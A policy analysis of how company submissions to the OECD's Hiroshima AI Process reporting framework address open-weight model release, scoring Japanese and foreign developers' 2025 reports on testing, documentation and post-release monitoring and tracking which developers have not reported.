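- Question 2 lists telemetry, the status data that software sends back automatically, as a way to find risks.
- Questions 3A and 6 describe users as end users, business customers and "developers using APIs", the connections through which other software sends requests to a hosted model. People who download weights are missing from the description.
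- Question 10 has a box for giving business customers control over logging and data retention, which anyone running their own copy already has.
- Question 11.B has a box for monitoring activity and logging access to detect misuse.
- Question 17 is about privacy policies, including those on users' prompts.
- Question 20 is about publishing statistics drawn from usage data.

An open-weight developer can still fill in the form by answering for whatever it hosts, and questions 17 and 20 also have a "Not applicable" option. But a reader can't tell from that answer whether the organization never sees prompts because it only publishes weights or because it only advises other companies.

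Question 13, on what organizations do after deployment, is the least informative about open release. One of its boxes is labeled "Conduct post-deployment monitoring", and the question doesn't require a written follow-up. A company with a hosted chatbot and a downloadable model can tick the box because it monitors the chatbot, and its answer won't show that it can't monitor the downloadable one.

The best place to discuss open release is question 2.A, which requires a written answer. The OECD asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. It gives "phased release" as an example of a safeguard. A developer could explain that it hosts a model for three months before deciding whether to publish the weights. A developer that sets a lower risk threshold for downloadable models could explain that in question 1A, which covers the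 threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

References to documentation are scattered across the form. Question 15.A has a box for technical documentation and instructions for use, and question 18 has one for giving "downstream actors" information or tools on data quality. Model cards are listed in question 9.A among safeguards for lawful data use, which is not an obvious place to look for advice on adapting a model safely.

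### What is a submission worth as evidence?

A submission is much better evidence of what an organization was willing to say in public than of what it does, because the OECD doesn't verify submissions or certify the organizations that file them. Each organization must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's rules also require it to report at least once a year, and the OECD may ask it for supporting information that stays private.

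These rules, and the risk of losing the listing, give companies some reason to avoid false statements but do little to discourage vague ones. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide for organizations preparing a report, presents the lack of formal audits as an advantage for small companies. In it, KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, describes how it used generative AI to draft its answers from public sources before staff checked them. That is a sensible way to save time, but a submission drafted this way is unlikely to contain much that the company had not already published.

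Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the answers in general in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution report and the most thorough outside review. They read all 24 submissions available by late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the form. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey results don't represent the whole field, but their reading of the submissions doesn't depend on the survey.

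They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organizations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links, and some organizations used links in place of an answer. A company can change a linked page after it submits its report.

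They also found that thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details about particular models, and only one took a mainly model-specific approach. This finding matters more for open release because a decision to publish weights concerns a particular model. If a company writes that it tests all its models before launch, readers still don't know whether it tested an altered version of the one model it offers for download.

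Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which amounted to asking whether an organization did something, not how. They recommended a mix of structured and open questions and separate guidance for each role, and version 2.0 has both. They also wanted organizations to state which parts of a submission an outsider had audited, but version 2.0 has no question about that.

The tick boxes make submissions easier to compare, but only on the subjects the OECD chose. In the first form, a company could write about open weights under almost any heading. In version 2.0, it can do so only in the written follow-ups, a box marked "Other" or the optional comments. Version 2.0 may therefore produce less information about open release than the first form did, even from a developer willing to share it.

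Therefore, if a submission doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the developer didn't do it. The developer may have run careful tests but described them only in a technical report, or left them out because the OECD tells organizations not to include confidential information.

### Have reviewers looked at open release?

None of the three assessments of the first round examined how organizations handle open release. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers the first 20 submissions. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes that report in ten findings, none of which is about open weights.

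Some of the ten are still relevant. The OECD found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that organizations used "graduated deployment", which could include hosting a model before publishing it. It also found that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Contracts work for a hosted model with known customers, but someone who downloads weights from a public page may never sign one with the developer.

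The assessment by Ema and colleagues comes closest to the subject. In April and May 2025, they interviewed people from seven Japanese and four American companies, for about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Interviewees were unsure whether to write about specific models or company-wide policies, and those whose companies both built and used AI didn't know which role to put first.

Some interviewees liked that the vague term "advanced AI systems" leaves room for open-weight models, but they were talking about using such models, so their remark does not show that the form works for a company that publishes weights. The interviews were too short and general to settle that question. Bogen and colleagues do not discuss open weights, although they note that the form's flexibility suits very different kinds of organizations.

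The OECD has planned another review and encouraged organizations that wanted to be included to report on the new form by 1 September 2026. It had apparently not published the results by the end of November, when its list contained 60 reports from 44 organizations but no new analysis. Of those reports, 25 were published in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. Because 31 of the new reports came out together on 2 October, the reviewers would have had little time with the published versions.

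### Four tests for a submission

The OECD form doesn't ask about open release, so a reader has to look for information about it across the whole submission. Four tests make that search more consistent.

| Test | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organization say that it publishes weights? | Naming a model or model family that people can download | General support for open source, or contributions to open-source tools |
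| Does it describe testing specific to publication? | Tests of altered versions, or a separate standard for deciding whether to publish weights | Red-teaming that would be the same for a hosted model |
| Does it give documentation for downstream developers? | A model card or guide for people who run or adapt the weights | Contract documents for customers of a hosted service |
| Does it explain monitoring after release? | How it learns of problems in copies it doesn't run, or a plain statement that it can't see them | Monitoring of its own servers |

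A link counts only if the organization says what readers will find there, because otherwise almost any company could pass every test by linking to its website. The tests don't apply to an organization that publishes no weights, such as a consultancy or a company that only hosts its models.

The four tests show whether an organization has addressed open release, but not whether it has handled it well. Judging that would require an agreed standard, and *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. A developer passes the last test if it admits that it can't monitor downloaded copies, because that is true and useful to readers. Failing all four tests doesn't break the reporting rules, since the OECD doesn't ask about what the tests cover.

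Adding up the results to rank companies would be a mistake. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of submissions at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues warn that companies might try to raise their scores instead of being open. That could easily happen here because passing takes very little effort.

A company could pass all four tests with one paragraph under question 2.A, and even a nine-page submission has room for that. The paragraph would name the model whose weights the company publishes and say that, before release, the company trained away the model's refusals and repeated its weapons tests. It would also say that the model card lists the safeguards a downloader has to supply, and that the company can't see downloaded copies but takes reports at a security address.

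## What do Japanese companies' submissions say about open release?

Japanese companies have told the OECD very little about open release. Nine published submissions in 2025, and four indicated that they publish models. None of the nine described a test designed for publishing weights, and only one explained how it learns of problems in copies that other people run.

All nine submissions are titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Two come from the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, three from the telecommunications companies KDDI, NTT and SoftBank, and three from the technology groups Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. The other is from Rakuten, which is best known for its online marketplace. ABEJA and Hitachi reported in November 2025 and the rest in April.

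The table shows how these 2025 submissions did on the four tests. "Partly" means a company gave some relevant information but less than the test requires.

| Company | Says that it publishes weights? | Testing specific to publication? | Documentation for downstream developers? | Monitoring after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | Partly: publishes a language model but doesn't name it | No | Partly: notes on training data | Yes: takes reports where it publishes the model |
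| Rakuten | Yes: Rakuten AI 2.0 | No | No | No |
| Preferred Networks | Partly: a link to PLaMo 100B | No | Partly: material on training data | No |
| SoftBank | Partly: mentions "publicly available models" | No | Yes: model cards | No |
| KDDI | No mention in Sections 1–6 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| NTT | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| NEC | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
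| Fujitsu | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Hitachi | Does not apply: no language model of its own | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only three answers clearly pass, each from a different company and on a different test. "No mention" is not a failure if the company publishes no weights, but a reader can't tell from the KDDI, NTT, NEC and Fujitsu submissions whether those companies publish any.

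### ABEJA's repository

ABEJA wrote that anyone can report vulnerabilities by starting a discussion in the repository where it publishes its large language model. It would also disclose incidents there. For software it hosts, it posts incident notices on the product's screen. No other Japanese company separated the channels for published models and hosted software in this way.

The arrangement costs almost nothing, but it reaches only users who come back to the page. ABEJA also did not mention a private address for reporting serious security flaws in the model.

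Elsewhere in the submission, ABEJA claimed that it deals with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse partly through "real-time post-deployment monitoring". It didn't mention that it can do this for its hosted products but not for downloaded copies. ABEJA passes the fourth test because of its specific answer about the repository, not this general claim about monitoring.

ABEJA's developers must consult the legal team responsible for AI risk before they start, and a model must pass predefined tests before the company releases it. If the results are bad, ABEJA may retrain the model. It follows similar steps for large-scale additional training. These rules are sensible, but they would apply equally to a company that only hosted its models. ABEJA didn't explain what the tests measure or whether anyone runs them on a modified version of the model.

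ABEJA's documentation is also only partly useful to a downstream developer. The company linked to notes on how it built the training dataset, which it said cover bias, privacy and fairness. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune the model would want to read these notes, but would also want to know which uses to avoid and which safeguards to add. ABEJA mentioned neither in its answer.

### Open release as a public benefit

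Rakuten was the most forthcoming about publishing models, but it discussed the subject only in the last section of the form, on human and global interests, where it mentioned its releases in three of the four answers. It named Rakuten AI 2.0, a pair of Japanese-language models, and said that releasing its models helps businesses, education and Japan's AI industry. It also said that community groups can use them for free to work on their own problems.

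These benefits are real, and the OECD asked companies to describe them, but Rakuten didn't mention the published models in its answers on risk. It wrote there that one department runs general safety and security tests, the quality control department adds "shipment checks", and specialists in privacy and intellectual property review systems before release. It didn't indicate that any of these staff treat a model offered for public download differently from a new feature on a shopping site.

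Rakuten develops filters that remove personal data and harmful information from its generative models' inputs and outputs, but it didn't say whether it publishes the filters with the weights.

Rakuten has also run a vulnerability reporting programme since 2023. The programme might well accept a report about a downloaded model, but Rakuten didn't say so, and its answer on monitoring covers only "our services", so it fails the fourth test.

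### Preferred Networks and the contract rule

Preferred Networks disclosed its open model only through a link. When asked about sources of training data, the company linked to a blog post, a paper and a Hugging Face page for PLaMo 100B, one of its language models. It introduced the links only as information about data, so a reader who didn't recognize the Hugging Face address would not learn that the company had published a model.

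Preferred Networks' answers on red-teaming are hard to reconcile. It wrote in one that it was "considering" red-team tests for its language model products, in another that an external organization would carry them out, and in two more that it conducted them "as necessary". The answers may refer to different products. Either way, they don't show whether PLaMo 100B went through such a test before it went online.

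The timing matters because late results would do little for the copies already in use.

Preferred Networks also wrote that it doesn't disclose test results unless a contract requires it. That may work for a customer who commissions a system and can negotiate for the results. People who download a model have nobody to negotiate with, so under this rule they wouldn't see the results. The company does publish some research on risks in blog posts and papers, so it may apply the rule less strictly in practice.

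### SoftBank's model cards

SoftBank gave the best answer on documentation. It publishes model cards for its "publicly available models", describing the training environment, model structure and limitations. It also said that its public documentation covers safety evaluations and suitable uses, and that new model cards reflect changes to a model. This is most of what a downstream developer needs, but SoftBank named no models, and "publicly available" could include hosted ones.

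SoftBank described its testing in more detail than the other three. Its testers attack a model by hand and with automated benchmarks to check for harmfulness, bias and invasions of privacy. They also use fixed sets of hostile questions for each category of risk. The safety team uses the results to train the model further.

The results of that training come with the download, unlike a filter. But SoftBank didn't report checking how easily fine-tuning undoes them, so it fails the second test, as all the others do.

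SoftBank is researching fingerprinting, a way to mark a model so that its owner can recognize it again. Its stated purpose is to claim ownership, but the mark might later help with monitoring, by letting the company find altered versions and warn the people who maintain them. This isn't enough for a pass, because the work was still research and SoftBank didn't connect it with safety.

### Risk ratings that need to know the user

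The second column may be blank partly because of how these companies rate risk. ABEJA looks at the use case, the user and the content of the model's output. KDDI also sorts risks by use case, and NTT assigns each use to one of three levels: prohibited, high or limited. This makes sense for a company that builds a system for a known customer, but a developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will use them or for what.

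SoftBank's method has a more specific problem, in that it may underrate the risk of free, downloadable models. It has four risk levels and considers the sector, such as finance or healthcare, along with the number of users and the revenue. If SoftBank published a free model that 50,000 people downloaded, the model would earn nothing, and the company wouldn't know how many of those people were using it. On those two criteria, the model might look less risky than a small paid service. SoftBank tells its staff to consider projected figures as well as current ones, but a projection doesn't help much when a model has no revenue and its users can't be counted.

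A developer could fix this by adding a rule that published models are rated by what the worst plausible user could do with them. A weak model would still get a low rating. That may well have been right for the Japanese models of early 2025, and the code asks for little testing when the risk is small. But none of the four companies made that argument. Readers would have learned far more from a sentence such as "we judged that this model adds nothing to existing open models, so we ran only our standard tests" than from a page describing committees.

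Some of the measures the companies described would still work after a model is downloaded. Rakuten removes personal data and harmful, sexual and violent content when it gathers training data, and ABEJA filters out data it has defined as inappropriate. This filtering seems aimed mainly at offensive or private material. Neither company mentioned removing technical documents that could help with weapons, the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

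### The companies that said nothing

The model developer in KDDI's group is a subsidiary, ELYZA, which KDDI discussed in two answers about training data. According to those answers, ELYZA automatically excludes offensive and sexual content, removes other harmful material by hand, and doesn't use websites whose owners have blocked automated collection. KDDI didn't say whether ELYZA's models are available for download. It also wrote that it shares the terms of use for advanced AI systems with actual users and does not publish them, which suggests it had hosted or contracted services in mind.

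A parent company that reports for its whole group should probably list which subsidiaries develop models and how each one releases them. Otherwise, readers see the telephone company's privacy policy alongside the start-up's data filter and can't tell which applies to which model.

NTT wrote mostly about systems that look up a customer's documents and pass them to a language model. For language models that the general public uses, it seeks third-party red-teaming, a stronger commitment than most of the others made. It doesn't disclose its training data. It said that it doesn't currently further train the foundation models in its systems, but elsewhere it described how it controls data quality for "the LLMs we provide", so readers could easily be unsure whether NTT develops models at all.

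According to NTT (2026), customers run version 2 of its own model, tsuzumi, on their premises or in private clouds to handle sensitive information. This arrangement falls between a hosted model and an open one. Like a downloaded model, tsuzumi runs on equipment that NTT may not be able to see into. But NTT knows who every customer is, can write monitoring into the contract and can offer all of them a corrected version. In its 2025 submission, NTT planned a help desk for each project and checks on the records of the model's inputs and outputs. An open-weight developer could also offer a help desk, but could not carry out those checks.

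Fujitsu also sells mainly to companies and public bodies. During the contract process, it can tell customers about the model's training data, performance, vulnerabilities and monitoring. These details would make a good model card if Fujitsu published them, but they are intended for customers under contract. Fujitsu offers its main language model, Takane, through its own platform for businesses that want a private environment. Fujitsu (2025) later announced a compression method that cuts the memory such a model needs by 94%, which should make Takane easier to run on modest hardware.

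Fujitsu mentioned open source in its submission. The company worked with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, to publish a tool for making AI systems fairer. This doesn't count for the first test because it's a tool and not a model.

NEC prepares a licence agreement for each AI model and system. It reports problems to each customer individually and doesn't share incident information publicly. This may be adequate for NEC's business, but if it published weights, it would need a different procedure because it would have no list of customers to notify.

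Hitachi avoided this uncertainty by stating that it does not develop or provide language models of its own. The other companies could have written "We do not publish model weights" so that readers would not have to guess whether an empty answer reflects a business model or an omission.

### Checking Rakuten's silence against its models

Rakuten's 2025 submission has almost nothing on documentation. The company wrote that it planned to release "the relevant documents" to comply with laws and regulations, and it answered "N/A" when asked how it shares the results of risk evaluations. It said it would disclose data sources where the law required it, with exceptions for trade secrets.

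Yet two months earlier, Rakuten (2025) had released Rakuten AI 2.0 on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence. In the announcement, the company explained how it adjusted the model to people's preferences and gave results on a Japanese test of 80 open-ended questions. On a page for developers about its open models, Rakuten also states that it built an earlier one, Rakuten AI 7B, on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from France, and points readers to a technical report.

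The "No" in the table's third column is correct for Rakuten's submission but misleading about the company, which had useful documentation and didn't mention it. Perhaps whoever filled in the form worked in a different department from the people who publish the models.

Rakuten's answer on testing is still weak, because the results in the announcement measure how well the model answers questions, not what a malicious user could do with it. Rakuten may have run safety tests that it never wrote about. The documentation it overlooked makes that possibility worth taking seriously, but it isn't evidence that the tests took place.

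Rakuten AI 3.0, a newer model, provides a second check. Rakuten released its weights in March 2026 (Rakuten, 2026). The model has about 700 billion parameters, making it roughly 14 times the size of the largest earlier model. A mirrored copy of the model card lists the exact size (671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used for each token), the languages, the licence and the commands for running the model locally. A card like this would pass the third test if Rakuten described it in a submission.

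The card gives less information about where the model came from. Rakuten writes that it drew on "the best from the open-source community", without naming a base model in that description. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a report that the company had not disclosed the underlying model. Downstream developers would need to know the base model to check whether the new model shares its reported flaws, as they can with Rakuten AI 7B, which is based on Mistral 7B.

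The model's size may help with monitoring. Even at one byte per parameter, the file would be about 670 gigabytes, far too large for an ordinary computer, so many users will probably rent space from a cloud company. Rakuten could ask those companies for total counts of the abuse they find.

### What has changed since 2025?

The OECD published new submissions from six of the nine companies (Rakuten, KDDI, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi) on 2 October 2026, after it had changed the form. The results in the table apply only to the older submissions, and the new ones may pass tests that those failed. Two other Japanese organizations, Ubie and Cognisant LLC, appeared on the list for the first time in 2026.

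Rakuten unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0 on 18 December 2025 and first made it available to its own services through an internal platform (Rakuten, 2025). It released the model for public download three months later. Rakuten developed the model under GENIAC, a government programme that supports Japanese AI developers.

This is nominally a staged release, and Rakuten could naturally describe it in the written answer to question 2.A of the new form. Readers would want to know what Rakuten looked for during those three months, what it found, and whether any result could have stopped the release. Rakuten had already announced in December that the weights would come out in spring 2026, and an internal trial is a weaker checkpoint if the company has already promised to release the model. It is also unlikely that anyone would try to make malware through Rakuten's own services, so three months without incident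 there would be little evidence about misuse after publication.

ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank were among the organizations that the OECD named in May as having pledged to report on version 2.0, but none of them had a 2026 submission on the list of reports at the end of November. NTT and Hitachi weren't among the organizations named in May but reported anyway. The OECD takes submissions at any time, so the three companies that pledged can still report.

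The OECD invites organizations to update their reports annually, but all three companies have gone more than a year without doing so. By the end of November, the submissions from Preferred Networks and SoftBank were more than 19 months old. ABEJA's reached one year on November 18.

The missing reports matter more for open release than for most subjects. Of the four companies that indicated in 2025 that they publish models, only Rakuten has reported again. The new round lacks the only company that explained how it hears about problems in its open model, and the company that gave the best answer on model cards. There is no sign that open release is why companies didn't report again. Small companies have few staff to spare for voluntary forms, though that explanation is less convincing for a company as large as SoftBank.

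### Japanese developers outside the scheme

Many Japanese model developers have never reported. For example, a list of foundation-model projects from the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries includes ABEJA, Preferred Networks and KDDI, but also Sakana AI, Sansan and Elith, none of which appears on the OECD's list.

Sakana AI is the most relevant of these to open weights. Its project aims to build a model for AI agents that suits Japanese institutions and customs, starting from open models to keep costs down. That makes it a downstream developer, whatever it decides to do with the result. It would have to work out which safeguards it inherited, which ones its own training weakened, and what to tell the new model's users. KDDI, which reports to the OECD, has invested in Sakana AI through its start-up fund.

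The ministry's list doesn't show which developers publish weights, so we can't use it to count the open-weight developers missing from the scheme. Several entries are for narrow tools, such as a model that reads invoices or one that describes security camera footage. The developer of such a tool would have little to report under a risk-based code even if it released the weights. It matters more if a developer missing from the scheme builds a general-purpose model or an agent, because other people can use those in ways the developer never planned.

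## What do foreign companies' submissions say, and which open-weight developers have not reported?

Foreign companies have told the OECD hardly more about open release than Japanese companies have. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported in April 2025, but in their answers on risk and monitoring, none described a test designed for publishing weights or explained how it learns of problems in downloaded copies. Many of the best-known open-weight developers have never reported, including Meta, Mistral AI, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

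The table shows how those four submissions did on the four tests. Microsoft's results are for Sections 1–5 of the form, which contain the questions on testing, documentation and monitoring.

| Company | Says that it publishes weights? | Testing specific to publication? | Documentation for downstream developers? | Monitoring after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes for AlphaFold 3, no for Gemma | No | Partly: model cards and open safety tools | No |
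| Microsoft | Partly: links to its Phi models | No | Yes: Phi model cards and technical reports | No |
| OpenAI | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Anthropic | No mention | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

All four companies have probably reported again since, on the new form, and those reports may pass tests that the old ones failed.

### Google's phased launches

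Google had been publishing its Gemma language models for more than a year when it reported, but it did not mention releasing them. It used the name only in referring to ShieldGemma, a set of programs that detect hate speech, harassment, sexual material and dangerous content in a model's inputs and outputs.

Google described only one model's weights as open, those of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of molecules. Like Rakuten, Google mentioned its release in the last section of the form, as a public benefit. That is enough to pass the first test. But Google didn't explain how it had decided that a powerful biology model was safe to publish, and it left out the language models that far more developers build on.

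Google relies heavily on launching products in phases. It tests a system internally, gives it to trusted outside testers, opens it to a small share of users, and then adds countries and languages. It does further testing before anyone under 18 can use a product. Google could take the first two steps just as well with a model whose weights it plans to publish, but not the later ones, because it can't confine a download to a small group or a single country.

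Most of Google's protections against misuse, such as filters and detection systems, also run on its servers, and only the safety fine-tuning comes with a downloaded model. Google also steers its models with system instructions, which the model receives with each request, but whoever runs a downloaded copy writes those instructions. Filtering the training data would have a more lasting effect on downloaded copies. Google said that it filters data for its frontier models under its "strictest policies", but did not say what these cover or whether Gemma counts as a frontier model.

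Google came closest to the second test in describing how it looks for dangerous capabilities. During evaluations, it gives a model extra tools and software to find out what systems built on that model could do. This is very relevant to an open-weight model, since strangers will build those systems. But Google did not mention evaluating a version that it had trained to stop refusing requests.

Downstream developers can use ShieldGemma to replace some of the filters that a hosted service would have. They can also use SynthID-Text, the watermarking software that Google published on Hugging Face. These tools are useful, but Google gets only partial credit for them on the third test because it didn't connect them or its model cards with any language model that people can download.

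### OpenAI before and after GPT-OSS

OpenAI reported on 15 April 2025, about four months before it released GPT-OSS. It did not mention publishing weights and wrote only that it treats "unreleased model weights as core intellectual property" and limits access to staff whose roles require it. Action 6 calls for such protection from any developer before release.

The rest of OpenAI's submission is about models the company runs itself. OpenAI looks for misuse with automated classifiers, fixed rules and human reviewers, and then takes action on its platform. It linked to a dozen system cards (its name for model cards), all for hosted products.

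OpenAI would need to rewrite at least one answer in its submission for an open-weight model. It wrote that most effective testing and safeguards come after the first and longest stage of training, and that filtering the training data adds another layer. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but filtering matters more once people can download the model, because it is harder to undo than later safeguards.

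OpenAI's account of red-teaming GPT-4o also does not describe anyone trying to build the most dangerous version possible, as its researchers later did with GPT-OSS. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them. For several months they had access to versions with different amounts of safety training, so some saw the model with fewer protections than the public would.

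The OECD did not publish OpenAI's next report until 2 October 2026, so for about 14 months the company's only entry in the scheme did not show that it had released a major open-weight model. OpenAI was open about the release elsewhere, publishing a model card and a detailed study of the risks, but a reader who relied on the OECD's website would have missed it. Even if companies report every year, a submission can be months out of date on a company's most important release decision.

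OpenAI could pass three of the four tests in its new report by summarizing what it has already published about GPT-OSS. To pass the fourth, it would have to explain how it learns about problems in copies of the model that it doesn't run. In 2025, it described a public form for reporting unexpected model behaviour and a bounty programme for security flaws. It could pass the fourth test by adding one sentence saying that both accept reports about GPT-OSS.

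The two reports can also be compared on who approves a release. In 2025, a group of senior leaders at OpenAI reviewed safety evaluations before major launches and made recommendations to management, and a board committee oversaw risk decisions. OpenAI did not say whether these people would apply a stricter standard to a release it could not reverse, because it was then describing only releases it could reverse.

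### Microsoft's links to Phi

Microsoft filed the longest submission of 2025, at 60 pages. It did not state explicitly in the first five sections that it publishes weights, but it linked to collections of its small Phi-3 and Phi-4 language models on Hugging Face, where people can download them. Another hint is the title of one linked paper, which describes a language model that runs "locally on your phone".

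Microsoft did better on documentation and clearly passed the third test. It said that it provides a model card for each model it trains and deploys, adds a technical report where relevant, and updates these documents after significant changes. In an answer about giving AI developers the information they need, it listed several of these documents for Phi, including a paper on Phi-3's safety training that would help a company decide what to check before adapting the model.

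In its answers on testing, Microsoft wrote that it had used "adversarial fine-tuning", meaning that it fine-tuned parts of its own testing system to write hostile prompts that were better at exposing weaknesses. The phrase could be mistaken for an attempt to make a model dangerous, but Microsoft did not change the model under test.

For its most capable models, Microsoft tracks three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert work such as AI research without supervision. It may deploy a model rated low or medium with "appropriate safeguards", while a high or critical rating leads to further review. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment. Microsoft gave no ratings for its Phi models, though a low rating may well be right for them because they are small. It also did not say whether the appropriate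 safeguards are different when anyone can download the model.

As an example of its response to misuse, Microsoft described a criminal group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into generative AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access to others. Microsoft revoked the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. It could revoke access because the services were hosted, but it cannot do this to someone who downloads Phi, its open-weight model, to misuse it.

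Microsoft devoted several paragraphs to the release of a feature that drafts summaries of radiology reports. More than 100 radiologists tried the feature in a private preview covering 40,000 reports, and Microsoft used their comments to improve it before offering it more widely. Readers would have learned more about open release from half a page like this on Phi than they did from all the links.

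### Anthropic as a comparison

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so three of the tests do not apply to it. Its submission is only ten pages long, and most of its answers refer readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub.

Anthropic didn't state that it keeps its weights private, and Google didn't state that it publishes Gemma's. So neither company told the OECD whether it releases the weights of the language models that matter most to its customers.

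Many of Anthropic's answers link to the part of the hub on voluntary commitments, which the company has evidently rewritten since it reported in April 2025. *Voluntary Commitments* now refers to Anthropic's compliance with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that came into force in January 2026. A reader who follows the links today therefore can't tell what Anthropic was telling the OECD at the time. On the current page, Anthropic lists the Hiroshima code as a related commitment and says that its safety framework covers how it protects model weights.

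### AI21 Labs, Cohere, Salesforce and Amazon

According to Wan and colleagues' transparency index, AI21 Labs was the only company in the 2025 round whose flagship model was open-weight. It filed a 12-page submission on 20 March 2025, before any of the larger American developers. But in May 2026, the OECD named the organizations that had pledged to use the new form, and AI21 Labs was not among them. By the end of November 2026, its submission was more than 20 months old.

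Cohere, a Canadian company, did not report in 2025, but it made the pledge and filed its first report in time for publication on 2 October 2026. It has released the weights of several of its Command models for non-commercial use, which the G7 would label "Weights Available". Its report suggests that the new form has not deterred every developer that publishes weights.

Salesforce has reported in both rounds, and its 2025 report is 34 pages long. It sells mainly to businesses, but its researchers have also published models that anyone can download. Like several other companies, it has to cover both its commercial service and its open research models in a single company-wide report.

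Amazon's existing submission predates its release of Ergo, an open-weight model. Amazon reported on 31 October 2025 and pledged to report again, but no new submission had appeared by 30 November 2026. It released Ergo the next day, as The Rundown AI reported in December. If Amazon keeps its pledge, it will have to explain how it decided to release a model that others can run without the filters and monitoring its safeguards have depended on.

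### Who is missing?

The next table gives the reporting record of the main developers up to 30 November 2026. It combines the OECD's lists with the names of the 17 organizations that, according to Ema and colleagues, helped shape the form.

| Developer | Helped shape the form? | Pledged in May 2026? | Reported in 2025? | Reported in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
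| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI21 Labs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Databricks | Yes | No | No | No |
| IBM | No | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | No |
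| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

The "probably" for Google is there because copies of both OECD lists have a blank where its name very likely belongs. Google certainly reported in 2025, because Bogen and colleagues name all 24 organizations that had reported by late November, including Google. The only later report that year came from Infosys, an Indian company. The blank for 2026 belongs to an American organization, which rules out Mistral and Chinese companies. It could in theory be Meta, IBM, Nvidia or Databricks, but Google's 2025 entry has the same blank.

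Mistral's absence is the most surprising, because the French company helped design the OECD's reporting form and promised to use the new version. No French organization reported in 2025, but ten others did in 2026, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Mistral may still keep its promise, but it missed the September date for the OECD's next review.

Meta also helped shape the form, but it did not submit a report or pledge to do so. Neither did Databricks, an American data company that released the weights of its DBRX model in 2024. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organizations that worked on the form had filled it in. One more, the Canadian software company OpenText, has since done so.

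A missing report does not necessarily mean that a company is secretive about its models. IBM has never reported to the OECD, yet it came top of the transparency index and publishes the weights of its Granite models.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot probably can't take part. According to Bogen and colleagues, an organization must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions, so we can't infer from the companies' absence whether they would be willing to report.

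### Why have eligible companies stayed away?

Neither the OECD nor Bogen and colleagues give any company's own explanation for not reporting. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025, but that code is tied to a binding law, so Meta's objections may not apply to a voluntary questionnaire.

Bogen and colleagues asked people from organizations that knew of the scheme but had not reported, and describe several general deterrents. Companies have to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. The benefit to their reputation is uncertain, because outsiders can't easily tell a company with strong practices from one with weak ones. Some may also be reluctant to make comparison easier if it would expose their own gaps. Small firms may lack the staff to report, and some specialized ones thought the scheme was meant for developers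 of foundation models.

The last two reasons can't explain why Meta, IBM or Nvidia haven't filed reports. A more plausible reason is that the benefit of reporting is uncertain, and it may be even smaller for open-weight developers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could reward good reports when they buy AI systems or choose partners. That would work better with a company that sells access to a model than with one that gives its weights away, though customers could still prefer free models from developers that have filed a report.

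Open-weight developers may also find the form awkward. They would have to answer questions about monitoring and user prompts by explaining what they can't see, while competitors can describe large teams and automated systems. No company has given this as its reason for not reporting, but a developer worried about appearances might well prefer to publish only a model card.

### What the gaps mean for the scheme

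The reporting scheme covers the leading developers of hosted models fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported twice, and Google very probably has too. It covers open-weight developers much less well. Of the five in the transparency index, only AI21 Labs has ever reported.

For most of the companies that both publish weights and submit reports, open release is a sideline. Google has Gemma alongside its hosted Gemini models, OpenAI has GPT-OSS alongside ChatGPT, and Microsoft has Phi alongside its Copilot products. Such companies can easily write about their main business and overlook the models they give away. Most developers for whom open release is central, and who would therefore have to write about it, have not reported.

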